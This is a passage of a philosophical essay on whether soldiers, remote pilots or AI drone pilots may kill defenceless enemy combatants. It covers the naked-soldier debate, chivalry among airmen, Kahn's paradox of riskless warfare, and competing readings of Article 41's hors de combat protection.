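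In a hostile review of May's *War Crimes and Just War*, published under the same title, Irfan Khawaja (2007) objects that May asserts all this without arguing for it. He writes that a soldier whose country is the victim of aggression will very likely care far more about his own unit's survival than about the enemy's well-being. The soldier may also prefer to win quickly by treating the enemy unfairly than to show them mercy in a long stalemate. May answers that soldiers must act compassionately unless somebody shows that compassion would significantly reduce their own side's security. Khawaja thinks this dismisses the problem, and he suspects May of designing rules so strict that nobody could fight a war by them.

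May is right that a uniform is a crude guide to how dangerous someone is. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a soldier who looks closely at each person, as May's test requires, might also decide that a certain civilian is a combatant. A rule based on status protects a civilian even when a nervous soldier thinks he looks threatening. Judging everyone by how dangerous he seems would spare soldiers who are bathing, but civilians would lose some of that protection, which is a serious drawback.

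### Restrepo's case for mercy and Zając's reply

Daniel Restrepo's "In Defense of Mercy" (2020) keeps the distinction between combatants and civilians but argues that nobody may attack naked soldiers either. He reasons that other soldiers are fair targets because they expect an attack and can take cover, call for reinforcements, retreat or surrender. A soldier who is bathing and suspects nothing can do none of this.

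Restrepo also argues that killing in war is permissible because it defends the killer or other people, and that a man in a bath usually threatens nobody. Restrepo says that killing him for what he may do later follows "the logic of eliminating tomorrow's threats", and compares this to bombing a recruitment centre. One soldier also contributes very little to a war, while his life has great value. Restrepo therefore thinks that soldiers should show mercy when they can, even at some risk to themselves.

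In a later essay, *Excuses, justifications, and the just war tradition*, Restrepo asks whether four traditional reasons for killing in war justify killing the naked soldier. He distinguishes justified killings, which are right, from excused killings, which are wrong but for which the killer does not deserve blame. This makes his position easier to accept, because he could say that Graves's sergeant did something wrong without calling him a murderer.

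Zając first asks whether the bather, who doesn't know he is in danger, is reasonable to believe he is safe. He may have been careless, by misjudging the distance to the enemy's lines or sleeping through a lecture on snipers. Armies exploit such mistakes all the time, and nobody thinks a soldier should be safe because his gun has jammed. If his belief is reasonable, his enemy must have taken great trouble to surprise him. Hannibal lost an eye and many of his men crossing the Arno marshes to surprise the Romans, and Zając sees no reason why he should then have announced his position to them. Zając then argues that every soldier is helpless at the moment he is killed, so helplessness cannot protect anyone unless all killing in war is wrong.

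Zając then denies that the bather is harmless. A soldier who stops to wash has not given up the war, just as a driver who stops at a red light has not given up his journey. Unlike a drunk who starts a fight in a pub, the soldier will still be willing to fight after a good night's sleep. He is useful even while idle, because enemy commanders count him when they decide whether to advance or retreat. Zając compares him to one of five men standing silently behind a robber. The victim hands over his wallet because he seems to face six robbers, even if the five would have refused to help.

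The comparison is a little unfair to conscripts. The robber's companions could have walked away, whereas an army may imprison or shoot a soldier who leaves. Zając could answer that the victim is no safer when the soldier is forced to stay, but then the argument would no longer depend on the bather's choice of company, only on the danger he poses.

Zając also doubts that anyone could apply Restrepo's rule. He imagines a sniper watching a trench where one soldier is taking a shower and another is cleaning his rifle. The second soldier puts the rifle away and lights a cigarette, which seems to protect him, but he looks out over no man's land while he smokes, which makes him an observer. If he picks up a book on strategy, the sniper would have to know whether he was reading it for work or for pleasure. Soldiers who spotted the sniper would also have a reason to pretend they hadn't, because they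 could then walk away safely.

### May a pilot kill a man who is dangerous only tomorrow?

Suppose the bather needs half an hour to undress, bathe and dress again. Zając's best argument is that if being half an hour away from fighting protects him, it should also protect reserves, troops resting behind the front and units that have run out of ammunition. Nobody could attack the staff of an ammunition depot, whose shells may take days to reach the front, or the officers planning an offensive for next spring. Zając calls this doctrine "War Presentism". He does not think Restrepo believes in it, since Restrepo accepts that armies may attack troops marching towards a battle. But if Restrepo rejects it, Zając argues, he cannot use the delay before the bather fights again as a reason to spare him.

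Restrepo could reply that the features count in combination. The rule on the wounded already works like this, since neither a wound nor inactivity protects a soldier by itself. So Zając cannot win just by showing that neither ignorance nor idleness is enough on its own. But Restrepo still has to say why the two together should matter. A soldier with a disabling wound cannot fight, whereas an unaware soldier in the bath is only not fighting at the moment, which is also true of the soldiers asleep in the depot.

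The law does protect some people who may be dangerous later, such as airmen who bail out of a stricken aircraft and prisoners whom their captors must release. Zając argues that these protections are hard to exploit because no committed soldier wants to be captured, shipwrecked or badly wounded, whereas any soldier would welcome immunity from attack while washing or sleeping. Captured and wounded soldiers also generally know their situation and can behave accordingly. This is a good reason not to write Restrepo's rule into law, but it does not show that killing a particular bather is right.

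A simple calculation seems to favour Restrepo, but if it is a reason to spare the bather, it is also a reason to stop the war. Suppose that two armies of 100,000 fight until each has lost 20,000 dead. On average, each soldier has caused a fifth of an enemy death. If we ignore the effect on who wins, killing the bather therefore takes one life and saves, on average, at most a fifth of one. The same is true of killing the man cleaning his rifle. Zając complains that Restrepo's arguments keep turning into pacifism in this way.

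Zając would also refuse to count the lives equally. In his view, a bather who is fighting for an unjust cause has no claim to have his life weighed against the safety of the people he threatens, and even a small gain in their safety justifies killing him. May puts the burden of proof on those who would kill the bather, and requires evidence that sparing him would mean a significant loss of security. Zając's position is more plausible during a war in which the bather's side is the aggressor, but soldiers often disagree about which side that is. Zając accepts that killing naked soldiers would be wrong in a war as bad on both sides as the First World War, though he adds that all the other killing would be wrong too.

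Zając's argument also depends on the bather returning to the fighting. Suppose an armistice takes effect at eleven o'clock, and at half past ten a sniper sees the bather in the river. The sniper may legally shoot him until eleven. But the bather will not be a threat within the hour, or probably ever again, and shooting him would gain nothing. If the sniper knows this, Zając's reasons for killing the bather no longer apply, and it is hard to think of others.

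Drone crews regularly encounter defenceless combatants. Brandon Bryant, who operated Predator drones for the US Air Force, described waiting for a group of men to go to bed and then killing them in their sleep, which he called "cowardly murder". Renic's *Battlefield Mercy* quotes him as an example of what a lawful killing can do to the person who carries it out. *Naked Soldiers, Naked Terrorists, and the Justifiability of Drone Warfare* (Restrepo, 2019) argues that targeted killings by drone rely on the same logic as shooting a bathing soldier but are harder to defend. The attacker may be wrong about who the target is, a terrorist may not be dangerous enough to make killing him necessary, and the drone may be less precise than the United States claims.

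### Chivalry among airmen

Airmen have a reputation for chivalry, and one famous case is well documented. On 20 December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with an American B-17 bomber, flown by Charlie Brown, that had been badly shot up over Bremen. The tail gunner was dead, others in the crew were wounded, and most of the guns did not work. Stigler flew alongside, escorted the bomber out over the coast, saluted and turned back. Brown reached England and reported what had happened, and his superiors told him to keep quiet. The two men found each other in 1990, and Adam Makos told their story in *A Higher Call* (2012).

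Brown and members of his crew survived to describe the encounter, but we have only Stigler's own word for his reasons, given more than forty years later. He said he could see the wounded men through the holes in the aircraft, and that shooting at them would have been like shooting at men in parachutes, which his commander had forbidden. No treaty protected parachuting airmen in 1943. The French helicopter pilot Morilhat points out in *Reflections on the ethics of air warfare* that even today there are hardly any treaties made specifically for air war. The rules for land warfare mostly fill the gap.

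Stigler showed far more restraint than the law required. A damaged bomber flying home has not surrendered, and its crew can return in another aircraft. Brown did return and finished his tour of missions over Europe, as Zając would have predicted. Whether Stigler was generous also depends on what one thinks of his cause. Renic notes that some philosophers think soldiers on an unjust side have no moral right to kill. On their view, Stigler only refrained from a further wrong, however much courage that took.

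Some stories from the First World War rest on much weaker evidence. The German ace Ernst Udet wrote that his guns jammed during a fight with the French ace Georges Guynemer, who saw this, waved and flew away. The story depends on Udet's word. Even if it happened as he described, Guynemer may have left because his own gun had jammed, or for some other reason.

There is better evidence that airmen respected dead opponents. When the German ace Oswald Boelcke died in a collision in 1916, British airmen dropped a wreath for him with a message calling him a brave and chivalrous opponent. But Boelcke had also written a famous list of rules for fighter pilots, which told his pupils to secure every advantage before attacking, keep the sun behind them and come at the enemy from the rear. The British who sent the wreath evidently did not think that denying opponents a fair chance made him dishonourable.

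Renic reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, British army helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks before destroying them, to warn the crews to get out. One pilot explained that they had wanted to feel at peace with themselves. These pilots gave up much less than Stigler did, because the Iraqi army still lost its tanks and the crews became infantrymen in a war that Iraq was losing.

### What armies still say about honour

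Some military manuals still include honour. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* names military necessity, humanity and honour as the three principles on which the other rules of war rest. It states that honour demands "a certain amount of fairness in offense and defense" and mutual respect between opposing forces. It explains fairness mainly as accepting that the law sets limits and not betraying the enemy's trust, rather than as sportsmanship. Britain's 2004 manual leaves honour out of its basic principles, which are military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality.

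Neither manual requires soldiers to spare the bather, and other rules discourage it. Renic cites a provision of US military law under which a soldier who "willfully fails to do his utmost" to engage or destroy enemy troops may face the death penalty. An American soldier who did what Lussu did might therefore have had to justify it.

Armies value honour mostly because it keeps soldiers within the law when nobody is watching. In *Code of the Warrior*, the philosopher Shannon French (2023) argues that a code restrains warriors for their own good as well as other people's, by making some actions unthinkable even in desperate situations. Renic discusses Australian special forces soldiers accused of killing a bound Afghan man by kicking him off a cliff. They had extensive training and presumably knew that killing a prisoner was a crime. He also reports a Red Cross study that found that values such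 as a "warrior's honor" influence fighters as powerfully as the threat of punishment.

French mentions the legendary knights of the Round Table, who had to grant all requests for mercy. This duty protects only people who ask, so a knight would have to spare a man with his hands up but could still kill a bathing soldier who had not asked for mercy.

### A fair chance, good faith and mercy

Sportsmanship, honour and mercy would lead a pilot to treat the bather differently, and only mercy would require sparing his life. A sportsmanlike pilot would wait until the man had dressed and picked up his rifle, so that he could fight back, and might then kill him with a clear conscience. Honour, in the sense of keeping faith with an enemy, would allow the pilot to shoot at once but forbid him to lure the man into the river with a false truce. A merciful pilot would let the man finish his bath and go.

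People often confuse these demands because many shocking cases involve several of them. Zając criticises Restrepo for borrowing three examples from the philosopher Seth Lazar. In one, coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait on the Highway of Death in 1991. Renic puts the Iraqi dead at 400 and the coalition's losses at none. In another, two men in civilian clothes murdered Lee Rigby, a British soldier, on a London street in 2013. The third is the shooting of a wounded, unarmed enemy. The victims were defenceless in all three cases. But people may object to the bombing because they think it was unnecessary, Zając classes Rigby's murder as perfidy, and the law already protects the wounded man. So none of these cases shows that ignorance of danger is enough to protect a soldier.

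Perfidy means betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender and then attacking. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. It allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, because they do not invite the enemy to rely on legal protection. A pilot may therefore hide behind a hill before attacking the bather, but may not disguise his aircraft as an air ambulance.

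Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that the law of armed conflict "has never been about ensuring a 'fair fight'". They were replying to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They write that war is about gaining advantages over the enemy and exploiting them, and that the law balances military necessity against humanity. Olsthoorn finds the same attitude among military leaders and quotes the American admiral Gary Roughead, who said he never wanted to see a sailor or marine in a fair fight.

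This is correct as a description of the law. Soldiers may ambush, shell and outnumber their enemies, and no rule requires them to wait for the other side to arm itself. According to Olsthoorn, the political theorist Yvonne Chiu thinks soldiers who refuse to shoot easy targets are making a category mistake, because war tests competence and was never meant to give both sides an equal chance. Olsthoorn adds that sparing such targets may prolong a war and so do more harm.

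But the objection applies only to sportsmanship. Lussu wrote that killing the Austrian in that way would be murder, not that he wanted him to have a fair chance of shooting back. A person can think such a killing is murder while approving of ambushes in general. The objection does not count against honour either. Schmitt and Thurnher mention only necessity and humanity, but perfidy can be militarily useful and cause no more suffering than a bullet fired from behind a hedge. The ban on perfidy makes sense because a false surrender betrays the enemy who accepts it and makes it more dangerous for anyone to surrender afterwards. Although the second harm can be described as a matter of humanity, the betrayal is a matter of honour.

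### Which of them can be a duty?

Keeping faith is a duty even towards an enemy with an unjust cause. A soldier who raises a white flag asks his enemy to lower his guard, and if he then opens fire, he uses his enemy's restraint to kill him. The duty does not depend on how vulnerable the victim is or on whether he will be dangerous tomorrow. The law already bans this kind of deception, called perfidy, so honour in this sense does not add to the people a pilot must spare. It does make sparing a man with his hands up safer for the pilot, who can expect the surrender to be genuine.

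Giving an enemy a fair chance cannot be a duty. A pilot who waits for a bathing soldier to pick up his rifle before attacking does not save him, and makes the war more dangerous for nearby infantry and the people they are defending. The gesture might be admirable, as a duellist's can be, if the pilot alone bore the risk, but in war other people nearly always share it.

Soldiers have a duty to show mercy to people who are *hors de combat*, but sparing the bather is normally a choice, and it may conflict with their duty to fight. Renic addresses this conflict with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes across a car crash and offers one of her kidneys to a victim. She breaks her promise to be at lunch, but her act is still good and goes beyond her duty. Renic argues that sparing an enemy can likewise be admirable even though the soldier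 neglects his duty to kill, provided that the enemy poses no immediate physical threat.

The woman in Kamm's example gives away her own kidney, but a merciful soldier may risk someone else's life. At Anzio, a sergeant complained that they should have killed the German, who would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Zając accepts that mercy would be supererogatory if the merciful soldier bore all the extra risk, but thinks it wrong to impose that risk on others, especially without their consent. Taken literally, this would forbid almost all mercy, since nearly every enemy who is spared might hurt someone. A more reasonable condition is that the extra risk to others be small. The Gulf War pilots easily met this condition. Trevelyan may not have met it, and Stigler could not know whether he had.

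The soldier bathing before the armistice is the exception. If killing him would protect nobody and gain nothing, the pilot cannot justify it and has a moral duty to spare him, even though the law does not require it. Such cases are rare because a pilot seldom knows that an enemy has finished fighting.

An army can allow mercy without requiring it. Renic notes that drone operators may refuse a request to kill a target, although commanders and the troops on the ground may press them to fire. This permission lets an operator like Bryant decline an attack that he thinks he could not live with. That is one soldier's generosity in one case, whereas a commander who gave a standing order to spare every bather would be accepting the risk on behalf of all the soldiers who might later meet those men. A developer who wrote such a rule into software would be doing the same.

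## Is an enemy who cannot hit back at a drone defenceless?

The arguments for sparing the bather depend on his being unaware and off duty, but the man with the rifle is holding a position and may well know that the drone is above him. Still, neither man can harm whoever is about to kill him. Some philosophers think this inability alone makes the killing hard to justify, and two of them have argued that the law may already forbid it.

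### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, raised the moral problem in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). In 1999, NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing an airman in combat. Kahn thought such wars strained the usual justification for killing soldiers.

That justification starts from the fact that most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. Many are conscripts, and few had any say in the war. They may still kill each other, because each is a danger to the other and may defend himself. Seth Lazar's review essay *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* attributes a version of this view to Walzer. The same reasoning explains why a soldier may not kill an enemy who has surrendered.

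If one side fights entirely from beyond the enemy's reach, its pilots cannot claim to be defending themselves, and the men they kill are no guiltier than soldiers who can hit back. Kahn does not ask the two sides to run equal risks, and he knows that every army tries to shift the risk onto its enemy. But he argues that, paradoxically, an army that succeeds completely loses its justification for killing. He concludes that such an army must behave more like a police force, which uses force against particular people because of what they have done or are about to do. Simpson (2015) applies the argument to wars in which a "Superpower" with technologically enhanced soldiers fights an "Underdog" that cannot threaten them. An AI drone pilot increases the imbalance, because the enemy has no human pilot to attack.

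The comparison with the police weakens Kahn's argument, though. A police marksman may shoot a hostage-taker who has no chance of hitting him, because the hostage is in danger even if the marksman is not. In most battles, an enemy with a rifle can shoot infantry on the drone's side, and defending them justifies killing him as much as self-defence would. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO had no troops fighting on the ground, but Yugoslav forces were still a threat to the Albanians they were driving out of their homes. The paradox is a problem only when the enemy threatens nobody, which is much rarer than killing from safety.

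### No duty to run pointless risks

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted aircraft in "Moral Predators" (2010), using what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to lethal danger, unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way no safer means could. This duty applies only if the safer means is not unjust and does not make the world worse.

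Strawser argues that a commander who has a robot that can defuse a bomb should not send a technician to do it by hand. Likewise, if a remotely piloted aircraft can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed one, sending a crew risks their lives needlessly. Anyone who still wants to send the crew has to justify the risk, and Strawser does not think that giving an enemy with an unjust cause a fair chance is a good enough reason.

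The principle seems right, and it is a good reply to people who think a drone attack is wrong simply because the pilot is safe. But it does not resolve Kahn's paradox, because it applies only to attacks that are already justified, and Kahn was asking what justifies them. Replacing the technician with a robot doesn't affect whether somebody should defuse the bomb, but if soldiers may kill only in self-defence, replacing the pilot does affect whether anybody may kill the man below.

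### Liability without mutual threat

Jeff McMahan rejects the self-defence account altogether. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that a person is liable to be killed, meaning that killing him would not wrong him, if he is morally responsible for a wrongful threat, even if the threat is not to the person who kills him. A bank robber cannot plead self-defence when he shoots a guard who has drawn a gun on him, because the guard, though dangerous to him, has done nothing to lose his right to life. McMahan thinks soldiers resisting an invasion are like the guard, however well armed they are, and the invaders are like the robber.

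On this view there is no paradox. A defending army's drone may kill an invader who cannot harm it, because he is contributing to a wrong, but an invading army's drone may not kill a defender, even one who is aiming an anti-aircraft gun at it. It makes no difference whether the drone has a pilot or whether that pilot is in danger.

McMahan distinguishes being liable to be killed from deserving it. A person is liable only if his death serves some further purpose, such as stopping the wrong he is contributing to. An invader trapped where he can do no more harm is therefore not liable, even though he joined an unjust army. Many other invaders are conscripts who believed what their government told them and who contribute very little to the war. Lazar argues that this creates a dilemma. If so little responsibility is enough to make a soldier liable, many civilians who support the war are liable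 too. If it is not enough, many soldiers on the unjust side are innocent, and their enemies can hardly fight even a just war without wronging them.

McMahan gives a drone on the just side a reason to kill the man with the rifle only while he can still affect the war. Goodman describes a possible example of a man who no longer can. A platoon clearing a town finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no provisions and no rope. The platoon is not pressed for time, but its commander orders three grenades dropped down the well. The fighter has not surrendered, but he cannot get away and endangers only someone who leans over the edge. Killing him is very hard to defend morally. Whether it is also illegal depends on what it means to be in an enemy's power.

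### The argument that he is already out of the fight

Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party" as *hors de combat*. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that as autonomous weapons improve, more and more of the soldiers facing them will be in their power in this sense. Their argument has five premises:

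1. A fighter in the enemy's power is *hors de combat* even if he is unhurt and has not surrendered.
2. The purpose of Article 41 is to protect people who are out of combat but not yet prisoners, so a fighter can be in the enemy's power before anyone captures him.
3. A fighter is out of combat if he cannot prevent the enemy from killing him and cannot harm that enemy or anyone else.
4. Whether this is true of him depends on what both sides can do in the particular encounter, as well as on his own condition and weapons.
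5. Some autonomous weapons will be so superior that it is true of some of the soldiers they meet.

These soldiers are therefore *hors de combat*, and the weapon may not attack them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Umbrello and Wood illustrate the third and fourth premises with an imaginary encounter in the 1991 Gulf War. A brigade of Coalition tanks, far from any other friendly troops or civilians, meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry. The Iraqis have only small arms, which cannot harm the tanks, and, as far as the crews can tell, no radio. The crews may drive on, disarm the Iraqis or take them prisoner, but they may not simply kill them. Umbrello and Wood then add Coalition foot soldiers to the brigade. The Iraqis are now even more outgunned, but they can kill the foot soldiers, so the crews may attack them.

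They apply the same scenario to a drone. An autonomous Reaper, on its way to kill an insurgent leader, flies over a heavily armed company isolated in the hills. The company cannot harm the Reaper, so the Reaper arguably must not attack it. If the Reaper were instead protecting a team of Navy SEALs who ran into the same company, the company's soldiers would be lawful targets.

This is what Umbrello and Wood mean by judging the status in context. The men in the hills gain or lose protection depending on who else is within range of their rifles, even if nothing about the men themselves changes. Protection can also change as a battle progresses. While an army is fighting its way into a city, it may treat every enemy fighter there as part of the battle, because even a badly outgunned one could harm civilians. Once it holds the city, arguably everyone inside is in its power. Umbrello and Wood conclude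 that no single test would suit every autonomous weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the criteria as the situation changes. They claim only that the law requires this, and doubt current technology could do it.

They also concede that the Iraqis need not count as *hors de combat*, because people can reasonably disagree about when one side is in the other's power. At minimum, they claim that nobody can settle the question by looking at one side alone. This is easy to accept, since being in someone's power is a relationship between two parties. Only the third premise would change how armies fight.

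Even if that premise is true, it would protect fewer people than it seems to. The Iraqis who fire at the tanks all day would lose their protection, because they are presumably committing hostile acts, however harmless. A soldier who sees a drone and runs for the trees might lose it too, since he is arguably trying to escape. Those who keep their protection are mostly men who stay put or have not noticed the drone. Umbrello and Wood add that lightly armoured drones will often meet enemies who are not powerless against them. The cheap drones flying over Ukraine are lightly armoured, and a soldier with a shotgun can sometimes bring one down.

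### What Article 41 was meant to cover

The older rule was narrower. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade killing an enemy who had laid down his arms or no longer had any means of defence, but only if he had also "surrendered at discretion", meaning unconditionally. Under Article 41, either surrendering or being in the enemy's power is enough.

Goodman reads this as a deliberate change. He argues that states agreed in 1977 that fighters who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy are *hors de combat*. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol supports him, since it describes a "defenceless adversary" as *hors de combat* "whether or not he has laid down arms". A small difference in wording could also suggest that the drafters meant something wider than capture. The paragraph on releasing prisoners concerns people who "have fallen into the power" of the enemy, the Third Geneva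 Convention's phrase for prisoners of war, while the definition of *hors de combat* requires only that a person be in the enemy's power.

The purpose of the article gives Umbrello and Wood less support. The lawyer Michael Cottier, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, explains that the rule fills a gap between when a soldier becomes *hors de combat* and when he gains a more secure status, such as that of a prisoner of war. His example is soldiers who have laid down their arms and surrendered but whom the enemy has not yet taken. This shows that protection can begin before capture, but not that a soldier who has kept his rifle and made no sign of surrender is *hors de combat*.

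Most specialists read the article more narrowly than Goodman does. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, reject a duty to capture, as Schmitt does. They hold that soldiers may use lethal force as a first resort against an enemy fighter until he is *hors de combat*, which they translate as "combat ineffective". On their reading, an unhurt rifleman who has not surrendered remains a lawful target, even when the aircraft above him is a drone.

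Umbrello and Wood know that the commentary goes further than most armies do. They suggest reading it charitably to fit state practice, and they note that the statute of the International Court of Justice requires the court to consult the writings of leading experts. But under the statute, such writings are only "subsidiary means" of determining the law. A commentary can help clarify an ambiguous phrase, but it cannot override the consistent practice of states, which have long killed soldiers who cannot fight back.

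### Artillery and high-altitude bombing

Armies use artillery and aircraft largely because the soldiers under attack can do nothing about it. If being defenceless were enough to protect soldiers from attack, most shelling and bombing of troops would be illegal. Umbrello and Wood acknowledge this objection, which they associate with Zając, and suggest that the commentary should have said "powerless" instead of "defenceless". Soldiers in a trench are defenceless against shells but not powerless, because they can shoot the infantry who attack when the shelling stops. For the same reason, aircraft supporting ground troops may attack soldiers who could never hit an aircraft.

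This answer works near the front but less well for bombing far behind it, as Umbrello and Wood recognise. They imagine a train carrying tanks and their crews towards a distant front. The law plainly allows an attack on the train, although nobody aboard can harm anyone yet. They admit that they have no direct response and can only observe that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a man knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks.

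They then change the example so that every strong bridge between the train and the front is down. They argue that the crews are now out of combat, provided the enemy can be reasonably certain the bridges will stay down. The enemy might still be allowed to destroy the tanks, but arguably only if it could do so without harming the crews. The enemy could rarely be certain about the bridges for long, because armies have engineers to build new ones.

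The first train raises a worse problem for the third premise, which leaves out how far ahead an attacker may look. If the train is a lawful target because its tanks will reach the front on Thursday, the company in the hills is a lawful target if it could march down and attack on Thursday. If only present danger counts, the company is protected, but so are the tank crews, and the argument becomes the War Presentism that Zając criticises. Looking further ahead avoids this, but then hardly anyone is powerless except people like the man in the well. Umbrello and Wood suspect that arguments for sparing naked soldiers prove too much, but their own argument faces the same difficulty over how far ahead an attacker may look.

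### Can the drone be sure?

One of the article's anonymous reviewers objected, in a published report, that the examples ignore how little soldiers know in war. The reviewer said the tank crews might reasonably fear that the Iraqis had heavier weapons out of sight, and asked how a drone could ever be sure that a company in the hills could not harm it. Another reviewer called the argument brilliant and said they had not seen its conclusion elsewhere in the literature.

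Umbrello and Wood replied by adding a condition to the article: their argument holds only when the attacker is relatively certain that the enemy is powerless. An attacker who is unsure may use force. But they think armies often know in advance that an enemy has nothing that can harm a particular weapon. They cite Somalia in 1993, where the American commander William Garrison asked for Abrams tanks and an AC-130 gunship and did not get them. They argue that Somali militias could not have effectively countered either, so tank crews outside populated areas would have known that the men they faced were powerless.

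Somalia is an awkward example because the same militias shot down two Black Hawk helicopters that October with rocket-propelled grenades, weapons designed mainly for use against ground vehicles. An Abrams is much tougher than a helicopter, so this does not refute the claim about tanks, but it does suggest that an army can be wrong about what a poorly equipped enemy can hit. If a drone's software wrongly classes an enemy as powerless, the drone may be the only loss, but the certainty condition also covers threats to other people. To meet it, the software would have to rule out any friendly patrol or village within the men's reach, and it cannot do that using a camera pointed at the men.

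### Would the rule reward weakness?

Suppose a commander has to move a hundred men across open country beneath enemy drones, with no enemy infantry nearby. If the men carry anti-aircraft missiles, the drones are allowed to attack them. If they leave the missiles behind, they are powerless on the march, and on the third premise the drones must let them pass until they come within range of somebody they could attack. The commander can therefore make his men's approach safer by equipping them badly.

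Umbrello and Wood deny that the powerless may exploit their weakness in this way. The tank crews may order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles for the tanks to drive over, and Iraqis who refuse lose their protection. They "must act the prisoner or the enemy", and cannot have the advantages of both. This is a good answer for a tank crew, who can make the order understood and wait for a response. A drone without a loudspeaker cannot make the marching men choose, so they would remain protected while still armed.

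The third premise also gives the stronger side a bad incentive. In the desert example, the tanks may kill the Iraqis once the tanks have vulnerable foot soldiers with them. An army that wanted to attack the company in the hills could therefore make the attack lawful by sending a patrol within the company's range. Under Strawser's principle, commanders should keep their soldiers out of needless danger, but this rule would give them a reason to put soldiers into it. A defender of the rule could reply that nobody may stage a danger to gain permission to kill, but it would be hard to prove that a commander had done so, because a patrol can have many legitimate reasons to be in those hills.

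### Wood's later view

Wood has since rejected the reading of Article 41 on which the argument relies. In a note to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he quotes the commentary's sentence about the defenceless adversary and calls the position "arguably incorrect". He now writes that nobody is truly defenceless unless he is incapacitated or the enemy has detained him. Wood argues that an unarmed man can still kill, and that no amount of firepower can make an enemy stop fighting, because until he is captured or disabled he can choose to continue, even if that means certain death. The note does not mention the 2021 article, but on this view the Iraqi platoon in the desert remains a lawful target until it surrenders.

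This reply to the earlier argument is incomplete. The Iraqis may be free to keep shooting, but their bullets cannot hurt anybody. Their freedom matters mainly because they are also free to stop. A man who could end the attack by putting down his rifle but decides to keep it has some control over whether he dies. The law can reasonably leave that decision to him instead of requiring a pilot to work out how dangerous he is.

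But this justification holds only if the weapon can respond to what the man does. If the drone would kill him whatever he did, he has no choice to make, and he is about as completely in its power as anyone can be without being captured. Wood accepts a related limit in the same article, where he thinks Article 40 arguably requires autonomous weapons to have at least minimal means of recognising people who are *hors de combat*, unless armies use them in ways that make this unnecessary, such as for a single strike that cannot be followed by another on the wounded. A drone that explodes on its first target would fall under that exception, but it might still give the man with the rifle no chance to surrender.

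## Should a machine's rule be the same, stricter or looser?

A helicopter crew finds the four soldiers one morning, a remote drone pilot finds them the next, and an AI drone pilot finds them the morning after that. Nothing about the soldiers has changed, so anyone who wants a special rule for the AI has to name a difference between the attackers and explain why it should affect which of the soldiers may be killed.

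### A right that belongs to the target

The best argument for a single rule is that the protection is a right of the person under attack. When a soldier puts his hands up and stops fighting, everyone on the other side owes it to him to hold fire. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow writes that troops who stop fighting and signal surrender can acquire the moral status of non-combatants. Civilians keep that status when the aircraft above them has no pilot, and it is hard to see why soldiers who have surrendered should lose it.

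Article 41 supports this view, because it protects a man whom an attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat*, even if the attacker did not. Umbrello and Wood note that this makes the protection more objective than some others in the law of war. If so, an army owes the man the same protection even when it sends a machine that detects less than a pilot would.

Air forces already reason like this about remote pilots. The Royal Air Force officer James Beldon reported in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) that Britain's Ministry of Defence argued its remotely piloted aircraft followed exactly the same rules on lethal force as traditional ones. Moving the pilot to the ground did not change whom he could kill, and on this view, replacing him with a machine does not change it either.

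In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood argues that the comparison with human pilots is a mistake. He says an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a soldier, and the law has separate rules for which weapons an army may use and how its soldiers must behave. He thinks scholars confuse the two when they start by asking what they would require of a human doing the same job. But the army owes a combatant who surrenders the same treatment whether it sends a rifleman or a drone, so his right does not depend on the drone resembling a soldier.

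This is a good reason not to give the surrendering man or the unconscious man less protection from a machine than from a human pilot. It is a weaker reason not to give them more, because what an attacker may do depends partly on his own situation. Suppose a police officer sees a man pull a phone from his coat, mistakes it for a gun, fears for her life and shoots him. The man had done nothing to lose his right not to be shot, but a court may excuse the officer if her fear was reasonable. If she had been watching him through the camera of an armed robot, he would have had the same right, but she could not have used that excuse because her life would not have been in danger.

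Two attackers can therefore have the same duty towards a man but have to take different amounts of care before they fire. Article 41 allows for this because it refers to what an attacker should have recognised "in the circumstances", which can include how much danger the attacker was in.

### The missing self-defence excuse

An infantryman rounds a corner and meets an enemy ten metres away whose rifle is moving. The enemy may be about to throw it down or fire it. Waiting another second would probably show which, but could also get the infantryman killed.

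Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is surrendering, and suppose that if he means to fight, waiting gives him a one-in-five chance of killing the infantryman. Firing at once kills a surrendering man with probability *p*. Waiting gets the infantryman killed with probability 0.2 × (1 − *p*). If both lives count equally, the two risks balance when *p* is one in six, so the infantryman could justify shooting a man who had a 10 per cent chance of being about to surrender.

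If a drone takes his place and nobody else is within range of the rifle, waiting a second endangers no one, so even a small chance that the man is surrendering is a good reason to wait. If a friendly patrol is close enough that a hostile man would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one of its members in that second, the risks of firing and waiting balance when *p* is about one in a hundred. These figures are invented, and they exclude any harm a hostile man might do later if he escaped. But the less danger an attacker creates by waiting, the more certain the attacker should be that the man is hostile before firing.

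Wood makes the same point when he sets out the case for autonomous weapons. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is dangerous cannot reasonably walk over to find out, because he would make himself an easy target, but a robot can get closer. Wood's examples are a child with a toy gun and a young man cleaning a firearm, but the reasoning also applies to a soldier who may be surrendering.

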